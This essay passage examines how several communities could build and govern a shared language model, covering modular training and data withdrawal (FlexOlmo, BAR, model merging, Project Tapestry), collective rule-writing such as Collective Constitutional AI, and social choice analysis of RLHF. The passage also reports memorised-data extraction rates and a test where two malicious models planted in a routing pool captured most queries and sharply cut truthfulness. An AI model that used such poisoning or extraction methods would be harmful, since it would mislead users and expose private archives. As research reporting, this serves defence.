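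The router sorts text by subject, regardless of who is asking, so a pupil in A who asks about C's funerals could activate C's module. But an operator can load different modules for different users. According to Ai2's *Introducing FlexOlmo*, data owners decide when their data are active in the model and who can use them. C could therefore restrict its module to people it chooses, which protects the contents better than a written instruction not to reveal them. C would still depend on the operator to load the right modules for each person.

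### Gains from the modules and the cost of removing one

Shi and colleagues tested the design with seven datasets that stood in for closed ones: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational texts, mathematics and Reddit posts. They trained one module on each dataset, using 50 billion tokens per module. The combined model had 37 billion weights, with 20 billion of them active for any one token. They tested it on 31 tasks.

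| Task | Public model | Specialist for the task | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 53.1 | 48.5 |
| Code | 1.1 | 21.0 | 17.2 |
| Writing news | 76.0 | 77.7 | 80.7 |
| Writing poems | 47.8 | 67.5 | 62.2 |
| Average of all categories | 42.4 | – | 52.4 |

The specialists were poor at most other tasks, but the combined model kept most of their skill and lost none of the public model's general ability. Shi and colleagues report an average improvement of 41 per cent over the public model. Their published averages, 42.4 for the public model and 52.4 for the combined one, give an improvement of 24 per cent, which is still large.

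Keeping the data apart lowered performance in the four-expert test. The modular version scored 47.8, while a mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data together scored 51.5 but needed about twice as much computing. With equal computing, the jointly trained model was trained on only half the data and scored 46.3.

Removing the news module from the full model made its news writing worse and hardly changed its performance on unrelated tasks. News was an easy case, though, because the public model was already good at it and the combined model scored less than five points higher. Losing the mathematics module would presumably hurt far more, since no other specialist scored above 13.6 in that subject. An owner of rare material therefore has more bargaining power than an owner of common material, and its departure leaves the others worse off.

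### Conditions of the removal guarantee

Shi and colleagues say that removing an owner's module guarantees the complete removal of its data. The reasoning is that the data only ever changed the weights in that module and its router rows, so deleting both leaves nothing behind. That is a much stronger position than unlearning in an ordinary model, where developers try to undo the effect of data on weights that everything else also uses. But it holds only under certain conditions:

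- The public model never learned from the same material. If an old recording of C's songs had reached the web as a transcript, the base model might know it already.
- No other owner trained on it. Shi and colleagues built their datasets so that they did not overlap, but real owners would have to check for overlaps without seeing each other's archives.
- The shared parts of the model stayed frozen while every owner trained.
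- Nobody trained the combined model further, or trained another model on its answers, while the module was in place.
- Everyone who has a copy of the module deletes it. Ai2 published FlexOlmo's weights, so no owner could recall a module from people who had downloaded it.

An operator can meet the conditions about frozen parts and further training by following the recipe. The other conditions depend on what people have done with the material elsewhere, which no model design can control.

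The guarantee also doesn't cover what leaks while the module is in use. To measure this, Shi and colleagues took 10,000 documents from the mathematics data, gave the model the first 32 tokens of each and sampled ten continuations. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90 per cent similar to the original. They extracted 0.7 per cent of the documents from the combined model, compared with 0.1 per cent from a public model not trained on them and 1.6 per cent from the mathematics specialist alone. The rate was 60 per cent for a model they deliberately overtrained with 100 passes through a small dataset.

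That last figure is the relevant warning for C. The mathematics module made about three passes through its data. If C's archive held a million tokens, training on 50 billion would mean 50,000 passes, and even a much shorter run would probably repeat each song many times. Shi and colleagues recommend that owners of sensitive data use differentially private training, which limits how much any single document can change the weights. In a tiny archive, though, that also restricts what the module can learn. C would do better to leave the songs out and train its module only on what the community is willing to tell outsiders.

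An optional final step may weaken the guarantee slightly. After joining all the modules, the organisers can tune the router on public documents that resemble each owner's closed data. They find these with a small classifier trained to tell that owner's documents from public ones. The tuning adjusts all the router rows together.

Shi and colleagues do not discuss how this tuning affects removal, so what follows is inferred from their method. The tuned rows for A and B depend partly on how C's module performed beside them and on which public documents looked like C's. Deleting C's module and rows does not undo that influence. The trace must be small, because each expert's rows contain only 131,072 numbers across the 32 layers, while its module contains about 4.3 billion. Nobody is likely to recover a song from the rows, though they might hold a faint hint of what C's archive was about. "Complete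 removal" is therefore strictly true only of the untuned version. The organisers can make removal complete again by going back to saved copies of the original rows, or by repeating the tuning without C. Tuning raised the full model's average only from 51.3 to 52.4, so a cautious group could skip it.

### Smaller modules and modules for behaviour

A module of 4.3 billion weights takes more than 8 gigabytes. If 100 communities each contributed one, the combined model would have about 437 billion weights and need nearly 900 gigabytes of memory. Danish Foundation Models, a project that develops open models for Danish, ran into this size problem when it tried to build on FlexOlmo. Its researchers want hospitals, universities and public bodies to be able to contribute without sharing their records, and they want users to be able to download only the languages and subjects they need.

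FlexMoRE replaces most of the full-size experts with low-rank adapters. Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026) reports that the best configuration outperformed full-size experts while using less than a third of the weights. Reasoning tasks needed larger adapters than tasks that draw on remembered facts. For a group like C, with little text and no large machines, an adapter is more realistic than a full-size expert.

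FlexOlmo's recipe also covers only the stage of training in which a model absorbs knowledge. A and B mainly disagree about how the model should answer, which developers teach later with example conversations and rewards. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) tried to make this later stage modular too in *Train Separately, Merge Together*. They found that freezing the shared layers, which protects FlexOlmo's guarantee, made the modules much worse at learning new behaviour.

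Their method, BAR, therefore lets owners change some shared layers while training on example conversations and all of them while training with rewards. The organisers then average the different versions of each shared layer:

S = (S_1 + S_2 + … + S_n) / n

A model built this way from modules for mathematics, code, tool use and safety scored 49.1 overall, compared with 50.5 for a model fully retrained on all the data together. But the modular model scored 38.7 on ordinary chat, compared with 48.9 for the model it was built from, which would matter to communities that mainly want a model to talk to.

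Withdrawal is more complicated here, and Morrison and colleagues do not examine it. If C deletes its module, every average that included C's version still partly reflects C's training. An operator that kept all the separate versions could average them again without C's, then retrain the router. That takes much less work than starting over, but the operator has to plan for it in advance. Training the router also uses a sample of every module's data, 5 per cent in the paper's tests, so owners would have to share at least that much.

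Adding the safety module raised the model's safety score from 74.9 to 94.0. If one community owned such a module and took it when leaving, the others would lose their common protections. The communities' shared floor therefore belongs in the base model or in a module that they hold jointly.

### Combining whole models

Communities can also contribute entire small models. The forerunner of this approach was Modular Pluralism, which Feng and other researchers published in 2024. A large general model works with several small ones, each trained on one community's texts. The large model summarises all the comments they generate for an Overton answer, uses one community's comment for a steerable answer, and combines the small models' probabilities for a distributional answer. The operator can add a community by adding a small model, without changing the large one.

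Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems*, tested a broader version with models from many contributors. They contacted 236 researchers and received 61 models, each specialised in something its makers were studying. They kept the best 32 for the main experiments, which left out nearly half of the contributions. They used 14 methods from earlier research to combine between 2 and 32 models, and tested the resulting systems on 15 tasks.

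Increasing the number of models from 2 to 32 improved performance by an average of 28.8 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 22.3 to 37.9). The best systems beat the strongest conventional models by up to 15.4 per cent (10.1 to 21.1). They also beat the largest version of Llama 3.1 by 17.2 per cent (11.1 to 23.7), although it has 2.4 times as many weights as all 32 contributed models combined. These intervals account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between repeated runs.

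The gains were very uneven. In each area, the best system beat the strongest conventional model by the following margins, calculated from the published scores:

| Area | Gain |
|---|---|
| General questions | 3.5% |
| Reasoning | 5.2% |
| Knowledge | 6.3% |
| Safety | 21.9% |
| Following instructions | 46.2% |

The largest percentage gain is the least meaningful, because another model scored how well the systems followed instructions on a scale with no natural zero. Four other automatic judges also mostly preferred the combined system at following instructions, but their preferences don't confirm the size of the gain. The conventional models were mostly open ones from 2024, chosen to match the age of the contributions, so the comparison is weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

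Results on tests of cultures and values are more relevant to communities. The best combined system answered 68.6 per cent of questions about local customs correctly, compared with 64.8 per cent for the best conventional model. The difference was larger on a test of judging whether a situation supports or opposes a given value. The best combined system scored 77.3 per cent, compared with 56.3 per cent for the best conventional model and about 50 per cent for always giving the most common answer. However, a model had generated the values in that test, and no community had checked that those values were its own.

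All 61 models came from academic laboratories, which took part by agreeing to the use of models they had already published. Feng and colleagues assembled and ran the systems themselves, and they say that they did not test collective governance. The experiment is evidence that many small models can be combined into a better one, but it did not test whether a people or a congregation could produce such a model, or would want to.

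### Performance and clean withdrawal

The methods that make leaving easiest did not perform best. Plain routing sends each question to one contributed model, so an operator can remove a contributor by deleting its model and taking it off the list. But routing scaled poorly, because picking the right model becomes harder as the list gets longer. In a related scheme, which passes a question along a line of models until one produces a confident answer, accuracy in mathematics fell from 53.7 per cent with 2 models to 38.2 per cent with 32.

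Routing was also easy to subvert. When Feng and colleagues put two malicious models into a pool of eight, the router chose one of them for more than 80 per cent of questions. The score on a truthfulness test fell from 65 to 19 per cent. Two methods that combined several models' answers showed no comparable drop.

The three methods with the best average rank all retrained the contributed models. The top method, model swarms, repeatedly moves each model's weights towards the best weights that it and the others have found, and ends with a single model. Since this requires models of identical design, Feng and colleagues first trained a copy of one standard model to imitate each contributed model. In the second-ranked method, sparta alignment, models compete to answer a question, other models judge them, and all the models learn from the winning answers.

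After either process, C's contribution is no longer in one place, so deleting C's original model does not remove what the final model took from it. A's model, retrained on answers that C's model gave or judged, would keep some of C's influence even if A withdrew it and ran it alone. Feng and colleagues rightly argue that contributors keep real leverage, because they can withdraw their models and the operator can reassemble the system without them. But for the best methods, this means repeating the search or the training, and the contributor cannot force the operator to do it.

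| Method | Where a contribution ends up | What withdrawal requires |
|---|---|---|
| Routing whole questions | In the contributor's own model | Deleting the model, and updating the router if it was trained |
| Models revising each other's answers | In the contributor's own model | Deleting the model |
| FlexOlmo | In one module and its router rows | Deleting both, and restoring untuned rows if necessary |
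| BAR | In one module and the averaged shared layers | Deleting the module, averaging again and retraining the router |
| Model swarms | Throughout one merged model | Repeating the search without the contributor |

A shared system can combine good answers with easy withdrawal. In one method, every model writes an answer, reads the others' answers and revises its own, and a final model summarises the results. This needs no training, so contributions stay separate, and it had the highest score of all on reasoning. But with 32 models it takes 65 model calls to answer each question, while Model swarms takes one call to a small model. A group that wants both good answers and easy withdrawal may therefore need more computing each time somebody uses the system.

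FlexOlmo falls between the two sides. Its router mixes several modules in every layer, which integrates them more closely than a router that picks one whole model, but each contribution stays in its own module. Its main test used at most eight experts. As Feng and colleagues added contributors, up to 32, two older methods of combining separately trained models improved but still performed worse than the best methods. Whether FlexOlmo would maintain its performance at that size is an open question.

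For most communities, being able to withdraw easily seems worth losing a few points of performance while the arrangement is new and trust is low. Merged contributions are hard to separate, and communities can still choose to merge theirs more deeply later.

### Project Tapestry

The AI Alliance, an association that says it has 205 member organisations in 29 countries, plans to apply these ideas on a much larger scale. Its Project Tapestry is meant to produce a shared base model and many sovereign versions of it for countries, industries, languages and cultures. The alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* describes a meeting in Paris on 7 and 8 May 2026 where about 30 people set out the first design.

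Participants would receive the base model and train it further on their own data and machines. They could then send back the changes in the weights, without the data. Reviewers would examine these updates and combine the acceptable ones into a new base model, and the cycle would repeat. Each participant could also keep a version that follows its own rules of behaviour.

The project starts from the belief that sovereignty means little unless the shared model performs nearly as well as the best commercial models, because people will otherwise keep using those. This argument for deep integration is plausible for a national assistant that competes with commercial products, but less so for a small community that mainly cares about who controls its archive.

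The planners do want to be able to undo contributions. They discussed keeping a history of every update and rolling back individual ones. In the first cycle this is simple arithmetic. If W_0 is the original base model and a, b and c are the shares given to each community's update, the new base model is:

W_1 = W_0 + aΔ_A + bΔ_B + cΔ_C

Subtracting cΔ_C leaves only the combination of A's and B's updates. But in the second cycle, A and B train from W_1, which already contains C's update, so their new updates depend on it. If C instead joined in cycle 2 and left after cycle 10, subtracting its own updates would not remove this indirect influence. To remove it completely, the project would have to return to the model from before cycle 2 and rerun nine cycles without C. Rollback is therefore a weaker guarantee than deleting a FlexOlmo module, and the workshop report does not address this problem.

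Christopher Nguyễn of Aitomatic, a co-organiser, names another principle, "anti-capture", which means that participants should not lose what they have helped to build because someone else changes strategy. The shared base and local versions serve this principle well, because a participant that leaves can keep running its own copy. But the architecture supports the right to keep a copy of the model better than the right to remove one's data from everyone else's copies.

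So far the project consists mostly of plans. The future milestones in the workshop report are choosing a starting model, experimenting with weight updates from at least two participants, cataloguing data and demonstrating cultural adaptation. After a later event in New York, the AI Alliance announced that the project's first issue (an entry in its public list of development tasks) was open. Dean Wampler, who helps lead the architecture work, named several unsolved problems there, including how to merge the updates and how to stop the model from memorising private data. The Alliance expects the first models in 2027.

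The plan does let participants choose how much they share. They can publish their data openly, let the consortium train on it without passing it on, keep the data themselves and send back only weight updates, or use it only in their own version of the model. A might publish its school texts, and B might send back updates from training on its teaching materials. C could use its public stories in a version that only its members run, and keep the songs out of that version as well.

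## How a community decides what its model should do

Before C can keep its songs out of a model and put its public stories in, someone has to decide, on behalf of 100 people, which stories are public and what an outsider may hear about them. Collective steering is a group deciding together how a model should behave. Inside one community it takes four steps, and each can go wrong:

1. The organisers choose who takes part. If C decides at an evening meeting in its own hall, members who have moved away have no say.
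2. The participants propose rules. Organisers can tilt the result through the examples they offer and the proposals they strike out.
3. The group settles on some of the proposals. A bare majority can overrule the few people whom a rule affects most, while a demand for near-unanimity may leave only rules too vague to dispute.
4. Someone turns the rules into model behaviour. Rewording can change what a rule means, and the model may not follow it.

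A community may use its existing way of deciding, such as a council of elders or a members' vote. Most experiments so far have instead tried new procedures, often with people who had never met.

### Choosing who takes part

Taiwan held the best-known lottery of this kind. Its Ministry of Digital Affairs sent 200,000 text messages at random and received 1,760 usable replies, according to the ministry's *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*. It then drew a sample that matched the population by age, gender and place of residence. On 23 March 2024, 447 people met online in 44 groups, 12 of them made up of people who work with digital technology. Seven experts had advised on the reading material, and the participants weighed policy options prepared by the organisers. Software divided the speaking time and prompted quieter members to talk. According to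 Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation, 436 people stayed throughout and answered a survey before and after the discussion.

A lottery stops organisers from inviting their friends and factions from packing the room, but people still choose whether to take part. Fewer than one in a hundred of the messages led to a usable reply, and matching the sample by age and region cannot correct the result if the people who replied were unusually interested in the subject or unusually trusting of the government.

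Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, describes the assembly in *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care* as a response to fake investment adverts. Tang says that its package of proposals won more than 85 per cent support across party lines and that legal amendments passed within months. Tang recalls that in the small groups, an idea moved forward only if its proposer convinced the other nine people at the table.

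Other records suggest a smaller role for the assembly. The Japanese note *2024/3台湾の熟義でプラットフォームに責任を求める声は減少している* quotes the ministry's survey, in which 85.3 per cent agreed after the discussion that large platforms should bear the main responsibility for the integrity of information, 3.2 points fewer than before. Support for heavy fines fell by 4.4 points, to 85.5 per cent. Discussion therefore slightly reduced a large majority that already existed. The cabinet had also recently proposed an anti-fraud bill, and Yu (2024), in *Taiwan Counters FIMI*, dates the shift of government and parliament towards fighting fraud to 2022. The assembly probably lent public support to a law the government was already pursuing. It dealt with policy on platforms and online fraud, and nobody asked it how a particular model should behave.

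In a small community, a lottery also has the weakness of representing the average member rather than the people with most at stake. Suppose five of C's 100 members are the keepers of its songs. A random panel of 20 would have an almost one in three chance of including none of them. C could reserve seats for the keepers or invite everyone, which is practical for 100 people but less practical for A's 600.

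### Settling on rules

In 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit organisation, and Anthropic ran the first experiment to carry public input through all four steps. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how they asked 1,002 American adults to write rules for a chatbot. The sample matched the adult population by age, gender, income and region, but the survey company could not balance it by race. The team also screened out people who had never heard of generative AI.

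Participants used Polis, an online tool where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's short statements. Each had to vote on 30 statements before adding any. The team first supplied 21 examples, and the participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and proposals they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They discarded "The AI should report illegal activity", for instance, because the model could not report anything. That was sensible for a program that only wrote text, but it meant the organisers decided which proposals could become rules.

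To choose among the 275, the team used a score called group-aware consensus. Software first sorts the participants into opinion groups according to how they voted, and then multiplies the groups' levels of agreement with a statement s:

GAC(s) = Π P(agree | g, s), multiplied over all groups g

The software found two groups. Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own list. This put the cut-off score at 0.723.

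Suppose C's members fall into groups of 80 and 20, and someone proposes that the model may describe C's funerals to outsiders. If 76 members of the large group and 5 of the small one agree, the proposal has 81 per cent support and would easily win an ordinary vote. But its score is the share of the large group that agrees multiplied by the share of the small group that agrees, which is 0.95 × 0.25, or about 0.24, so it fails. At a cut-off of 0.723, any six members of the small group or any 23 members of the large one can block a rule by not agreeing to it.

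*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises the objection that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The score answers this objection only for minorities that the software detects. If C's five keepers vote like their neighbours on everything except songs, the software will put them in the group of 80. If all five then object to something, they lower that group's agreement by about 6 percentage points, which is rarely enough to block it.

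The power to block a rule is also useful only to people who are content with what the model does without one. If a proposed rule would stop the model from reciting the songs, six members who want a franker model can block it, and the model will keep reciting them. C can avoid this by agreeing beforehand that the model will not discuss a restricted subject until a rule allows it.

### From rules to behaviour

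Huang and colleagues reworded the winning statements as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". In constitutional AI, the training method they used, a model picks the better of two answers according to such a principle, and developers train on its choices. The team trained one model on the public's list and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. About half the ideas in the two lists overlapped. The public's list put more weight on impartiality and on the needs of disabled people, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

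The models differed most clearly in a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives it too little information. The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories, with a comparatively large reduction for disability. The two models performed almost equally well on general knowledge (72.3 and 72.4 per cent) and school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2 per cent). Human raters saw no significant difference in helpfulness. Their ratings put the models 22 points apart on a scale of harm, which corresponds to one model winning about 53 per cent of comparisons, but the paper labels the scale "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it is unclear which model won.

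The public's model was also 2 to 3 points worse at matching Americans' political opinions, whatever their leaning. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give opinions more often. People who asked for an impartial model got one that matched their opinions less closely, which is a reason not to use that match to measure what users want.

These comparisons show that changing the list changed the model, but not that the model follows the list. Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure this, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that research had not yet established how far a model trained this way follows a given principle. Huang and colleagues also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. C would need to settle at least the obvious conflicts itself, such as whether an honest answer about mourning may include the words of a song.

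### Communities that wrote rules and rarely used the chatbots

CIP later built tools that let any group repeat the process. Its *Community Models* describes three of the groups that tried them. One group, Sri Lankan journalists who cover technology policy, wanted a model that was fluent in Sinhala, Tamil and English and could explain technical ideas with local examples. Another, Nigerian digital influencers, wanted help with privacy and misinformation, respect for the country's different cultures and religions, and a preference for solutions led by the community over outside intervention.

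The Second Life Project, a community centred on people returning to society after long prison terms, wrote the most specific rules. Its members needed a safe place to ask questions, because therapists employed by parole departments can tell parole agents what they hear. The rules required the model to put legal counsel before contact with a parole officer and to take account of the trauma of long imprisonment.

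Members of each group proposed and voted on principles in Polis, and group-aware consensus determined which ones went into the constitution. CIP applied the constitution without retraining a model. For each question, the system compares the question with the constitution, drafts an answer, checks the draft against the principles and revises it. This is a more elaborate version of giving a model written instructions, and a group can change its rules without paying for new training.

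All three groups finished their constitutions and deployed the resulting models, but members often made little use of them afterwards. CIP gives no usage figures. Its main explanation is that the models were personal assistants, and that people can usually get a different answer from a leading commercial chatbot by rephrasing the request. It also found that people agree quickly on values such as fairness before they have identified anything that existing models get wrong. Members had no strong practical reason to switch, and CIP had no firm plan for getting the chatbots to them.

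The explanation is plausible, but CIP did not test it against simpler ones, such as inconvenience or slow answers. If it is right, a community should start by collecting bad answers its members have received, then write rules to correct them. CIP also concludes that collective rules matter most where an individual cannot adjust the system, as with a school district's tutoring software, a hospital's triage or a court's case management.

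A model shared by several communities falls partly into that category. A member of B who dislikes an answer about death can rephrase the question, but a member of C cannot protect C's songs that way, because their protection depends on the shared floor. Low use of a community's own chatbot is therefore weak evidence that its members do not care about the rules.

### Consultation, vote and veto

The power a procedure gives its participants depends on what happens when they disagree with whoever runs it. In a consultation, they can state their views, but someone else decides. In a vote, their choices determine the result under a fixed rule, though any of them may be outvoted. A veto lets a person or group block a decision whatever the others want, but not impose a different one.

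OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a consultation of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, all of whom could read English. For each of 5 to 20 prompts on contested subjects, participants ranked four possible answers and gave their reasons. They did not review OpenAI's Model Spec, the published document that sets out how its models should behave. A model told to apply the Spec ranked the same answers and agreed with people about 80 per cent of the time, though OpenAI acknowledges that part of that agreement may come from the model's earlier training on human preferences. The disagreements were mostly about politics, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

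Researchers and a reasoning model turned the gaps into proposals. After internal review, OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) mentions a change to the guidelines on political content. Participants did not get to check the final proposals. OpenAI also said that public input was less likely to change rules with more authority over developers and users, so the public had the least influence on the rules that nobody can override.

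In January 2026 OpenAI released the roughly 15,000 criteria that participants had written and rated for 986 prompts. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) used these criteria to score answers, then compared the scores with the preferences of 982 people, some of whom were new to the project. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking in about three quarters of the comparisons.

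A shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt, so it can omit disagreements. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, for example, some participants wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while others wanted the Islamic context. The short version omits both preferences. A community that summarised its views on mourning this way could lose the disagreement it most needed to discuss. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short version often reflects the dominant views, and they stress that the criteria represent the participants and not OpenAI.

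OpenAI's staff still decide what its Model Spec says. According to the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee may propose a change, people from several departments approve the final text, and public feedback is one of several sources. OpenAI also published a set of test scenarios to check whether its models follow the Spec. A community could write similar scenarios for the fourth step, because a rule is much easier to enforce when it comes with a test question.

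This pattern was common well before these exercises. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, reviewed 80 research projects that used participatory methods to design many kinds of AI system, and interviewed 12 of the people behind them. All 80 let participants influence the user interface. Only 8 let them shape the system's purpose, and only 8 let them influence the model itself, for example its inputs or what it optimised. The project leaders chose the participants in 74 projects. Of the 68 projects that collected preferences or values through surveys, interviews and similar methods, 57 approached people only once.

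None of the 80 cases Delgado and colleagues found allowed participants to rule out using AI. This is partly because of how they found the cases, since a group that had rejected AI at the outset was unlikely to appear in a paper about designing it. Their search method doesn't explain the narrow choice of subjects as easily.

| Case | What participants did | Who had the last word | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
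| Collective Constitutional AI | Voted on rules for an experimental model | The score, with a cut-off and wording set by researchers; Anthropic for its products | Vote on the experiment, consultation on the products |
| Community Models | Wrote and voted on rules for their own chatbot | The score | Vote, with blocking power for each detected opinion group |
| Taiwan's assembly | Discussed policies and answered surveys | Cabinet and parliament | Consultation |
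| OpenAI's exercise | Ranked sample answers and wrote criteria | OpenAI's staff | Consultation |
| The 80 projects | Mostly gave preferences once | Mostly the project leaders | Mostly consultation |

The double entry for Collective Constitutional AI matters because the participants' votes were binding within the experiment but had almost no effect outside it. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (Peter and Devlin, 2025) reports that Anthropic adopted only one of the publicly voted principles in its later models.

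There is a reasonable case for consulting the public. One practitioner interviewed by Delgado and colleagues admitted that participation might mean two hours of someone's time, but argued that this was "better than nothing". Another pointed out that people cannot vote a hundred times a day on how a system should allocate resources. Consultation can bring out knowledge that experts lack, and CIP believes outside experts would probably have missed the rule about parole officers. Consultation also leaves the decision with people who can weigh dangers that are not visible in any single answer. OpenAI's example is permissive rules that look harmless in one conversation but could allow mass political manipulation.

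Critics reply that consultation can make a decision look shared when it was not. In 1969 the urban planner Sherry Arnstein placed consultation among the "tokenism" rungs of her ladder of citizen participation, well below citizen control. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle* applies her ladder to AI and warns that "We consulted the community" can become a justification for launching a system over which the community has no further authority. It also acknowledges that sharing power can be expensive, citing a project in Malawi where travel, translation and payments to participants cost more than a typical AI development budget allows.

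Consulting people without letting them decide is easiest to defend when they have some other power over whoever does. Taiwan's ministry called the assembly's views "important references" for policy, and voters can remove a government that ignores them. OpenAI's participants have no comparable power over the company. The defence largely fails for a sovereign model, because if a community is only consulted about the model's rules of behaviour, someone else controls those rules.

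C can make different decisions in different ways. It might ask its members informally about the model's tone, vote on how the model describes the community's customs, and give the five keepers a veto over anything involving the songs. The veto would have to cover later changes as well as the first set of rules, because an operator that replaces the base model can change how the system behaves without altering C's instructions. The keepers would therefore need to test each new version and be able to stop it from answering questions about C until they are satisfied.

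## Who decides when communities disagree

A veto for the keepers can protect the songs from other members of C, but A and B share the model and may want something different from it. Suppose all 1,000 members vote on whether the model may recite C's restricted songs:

| Community | Yes | No | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 420 | 180 | 70% |
| B | 180 | 120 | 60% |
| C | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| All | 605 | 395 | 60.5% |

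If every member's vote counts equally, the model may recite the songs. If each community has one vote, the proposal still passes, by two to one. If each community decides the matters that belong to it, only C's vote counts and the model may not recite the songs.

Group-aware consensus, which multiplies the levels of agreement in different groups, would not settle the question either. With the three communities as the groups, permission to recite scores 0.021 (0.70 × 0.60 × 0.05) and a ban scores 0.114 (0.30 × 0.40 × 0.95). Both are far below the cut-off of 0.723 in the American experiment, so the outcome would depend on what the model does when there is no rule.

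The third rule gives the result C wants, but the communities must first agree on what belongs to whom. The songs are an easy case because C made them and already restricts them. If B and C tell the same story about a flood, and only C thinks it is secret, neither can decide alone without deciding for the other.

### The reverse case and the shared floor

Now suppose C wants the model to withhold medical information, for example about contraception, from C's own members. Sixty of C's members vote for this, along with 5 per cent of A and 10 per cent of B. That makes 120 votes out of 1,000, so a pooled vote rejects the proposal, and a vote by community rejects it by two to one. But if C decides matters belonging to C, the model withholds the information. This rule protected the songs, but here it leaves a woman in C without advice she may need. She could get that advice under either of the other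 two rules, although they failed C over the songs.

The cases differ in who is affected. Withholding the songs means a pupil in A misses something she would have liked to hear, while withholding medical information may harm a member of C, perhaps one who voted against the restriction.

This is the argument for a shared set of minimum rules, which need to protect communities from one another and individuals from their own community. One rule might bar the model from disclosing material that a community restricts. Another might bar communities from making the model withhold health information from an adult who asks for it.

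Even the wording of these two rules is open to dispute. If one of C's restricted songs describes how to prepare a medicinal plant, the first rule requires the model to stay silent and the second requires it to answer. The model could explain what the plant does and when it is dangerous without quoting the song, but C may reply that only an outsider would separate the remedy from the song. The communities may also disagree about whether a 15-year-old girl should get the same answer as an adult.

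The communities must also decide how to adopt the floor. If a pooled vote decides, A can write it alone. If every community must agree, C can block the health rule. They could instead put both protections in the founding agreement and require a majority in each community to change it. A and B could not then remove the protection for the songs without C's agreement, and C could not repeal the health rule on its own. However, mistakes in the founding agreement would be just as hard to correct. C would also have to accept the health rule to join, which is fair only if it has a reasonable alternative to joining.

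### What social choice theory adds

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Its most famous result is the impossibility theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. It applies when a finite number of voters rank at least three options and a method combines their rankings under these conditions:

- The method works whatever rankings the voters have.
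- It produces a complete ranking that does not go round in a circle.
- If every voter prefers X to Y, the group ranking does too.
- The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how the voters rank those two, and not on what they think of Z.

Arrow proved that only a dictatorship, in which one voter's preferences always become the group's, meets all four conditions. The theorem doesn't apply to the vote on reciting songs because that vote has only two options, and simple majority rule meets the conditions when there are two. The communities' problem in that vote is deciding whose ballots to count, and the theorem takes the set of voters as given.

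With three options, the choice of voting method can determine the winner. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 ballots. Here the same ballots decide what the model should offer first to someone who asks about a death: medical facts, religious teaching or an introduction to the elders.

| Voters | First choice | Second | Third |
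|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Facts | Teaching | Elders |
| 4 | Facts | Elders | Teaching |
| 9 | Teaching | Elders | Facts |
| 4 | Elders | Facts | Teaching |
| 2 | Elders | Teaching | Facts |

The Borda count gives two points for each first choice and one for each second. The elders win with 25 points, ahead of teaching with 24 and facts with 20. Instant runoff first eliminates the elders, the option with the fewest first choices, and facts then beat teaching by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. Facts beat teaching by 12 to 11, teaching beats the elders by 13 to 10, and the elders beat facts by 15 to 8. Because these majorities form a circle, the method discards the narrowest victory, and teaching wins.

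The ballots also illustrate the fourth condition. If the organisers drop the facts option, which has the lowest Borda score, the winner changes from the elders to teaching, by 13 to 10. Conitzer and colleagues draw the usual lesson from Arrow's theorem, which is to relax this condition and choose openly among the methods that remain.

Conitzer and colleagues propose treating alignment as a problem of social choice. In ordinary training, one person typically compares or ranks the answers to a given question, and the developer fits a single scoring program to everyone's judgements. Under their proposal, a jury would rank the answers to each question, and the developer would combine the rankings by a stated method before training. Alternatively, the developer could model each kind of person separately, simulate a representative population and have it vote. This vote could even take place when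 a user asks a question. With both approaches, the voting rule is written down, so people can object to it.

The choice of raters can also change the verdict. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences (2026)* simulated panels of five raters judging whether answers were harmful. On 17 prompts, the majority verdict flipped when panels were drawn only from the more consistent raters, who were also stricter, instead of from all raters.

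### How far training on pooled preferences can go wrong

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences (2026)* points out that Arrow's theorem does not apply directly to this training, which fits continuous scores instead of ranking a short list of options. Other results do apply. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers estimate a single score for each answer and treat disagreement between raters as random noise.

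Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the estimated scores rank the answers exactly as a Borda count would, assuming unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for every answer. With the 23 ballots above, and every pair compared equally often, the developer would therefore train the model to refer people to the elders. Borda counts tend to favour answers that most people find acceptable over those that some love and others hate.

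They are also sensitive to near-copies. Suppose the model had produced two almost identical versions of the religious answer, and the voters preferred one to the other by 12 to 11. That version would get 36 head-to-head votes, the other version and the elders 35 each, and facts 32, so adding a paraphrase would have changed the winner. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that are similar to many others, but someone has to choose how to measure similarity.

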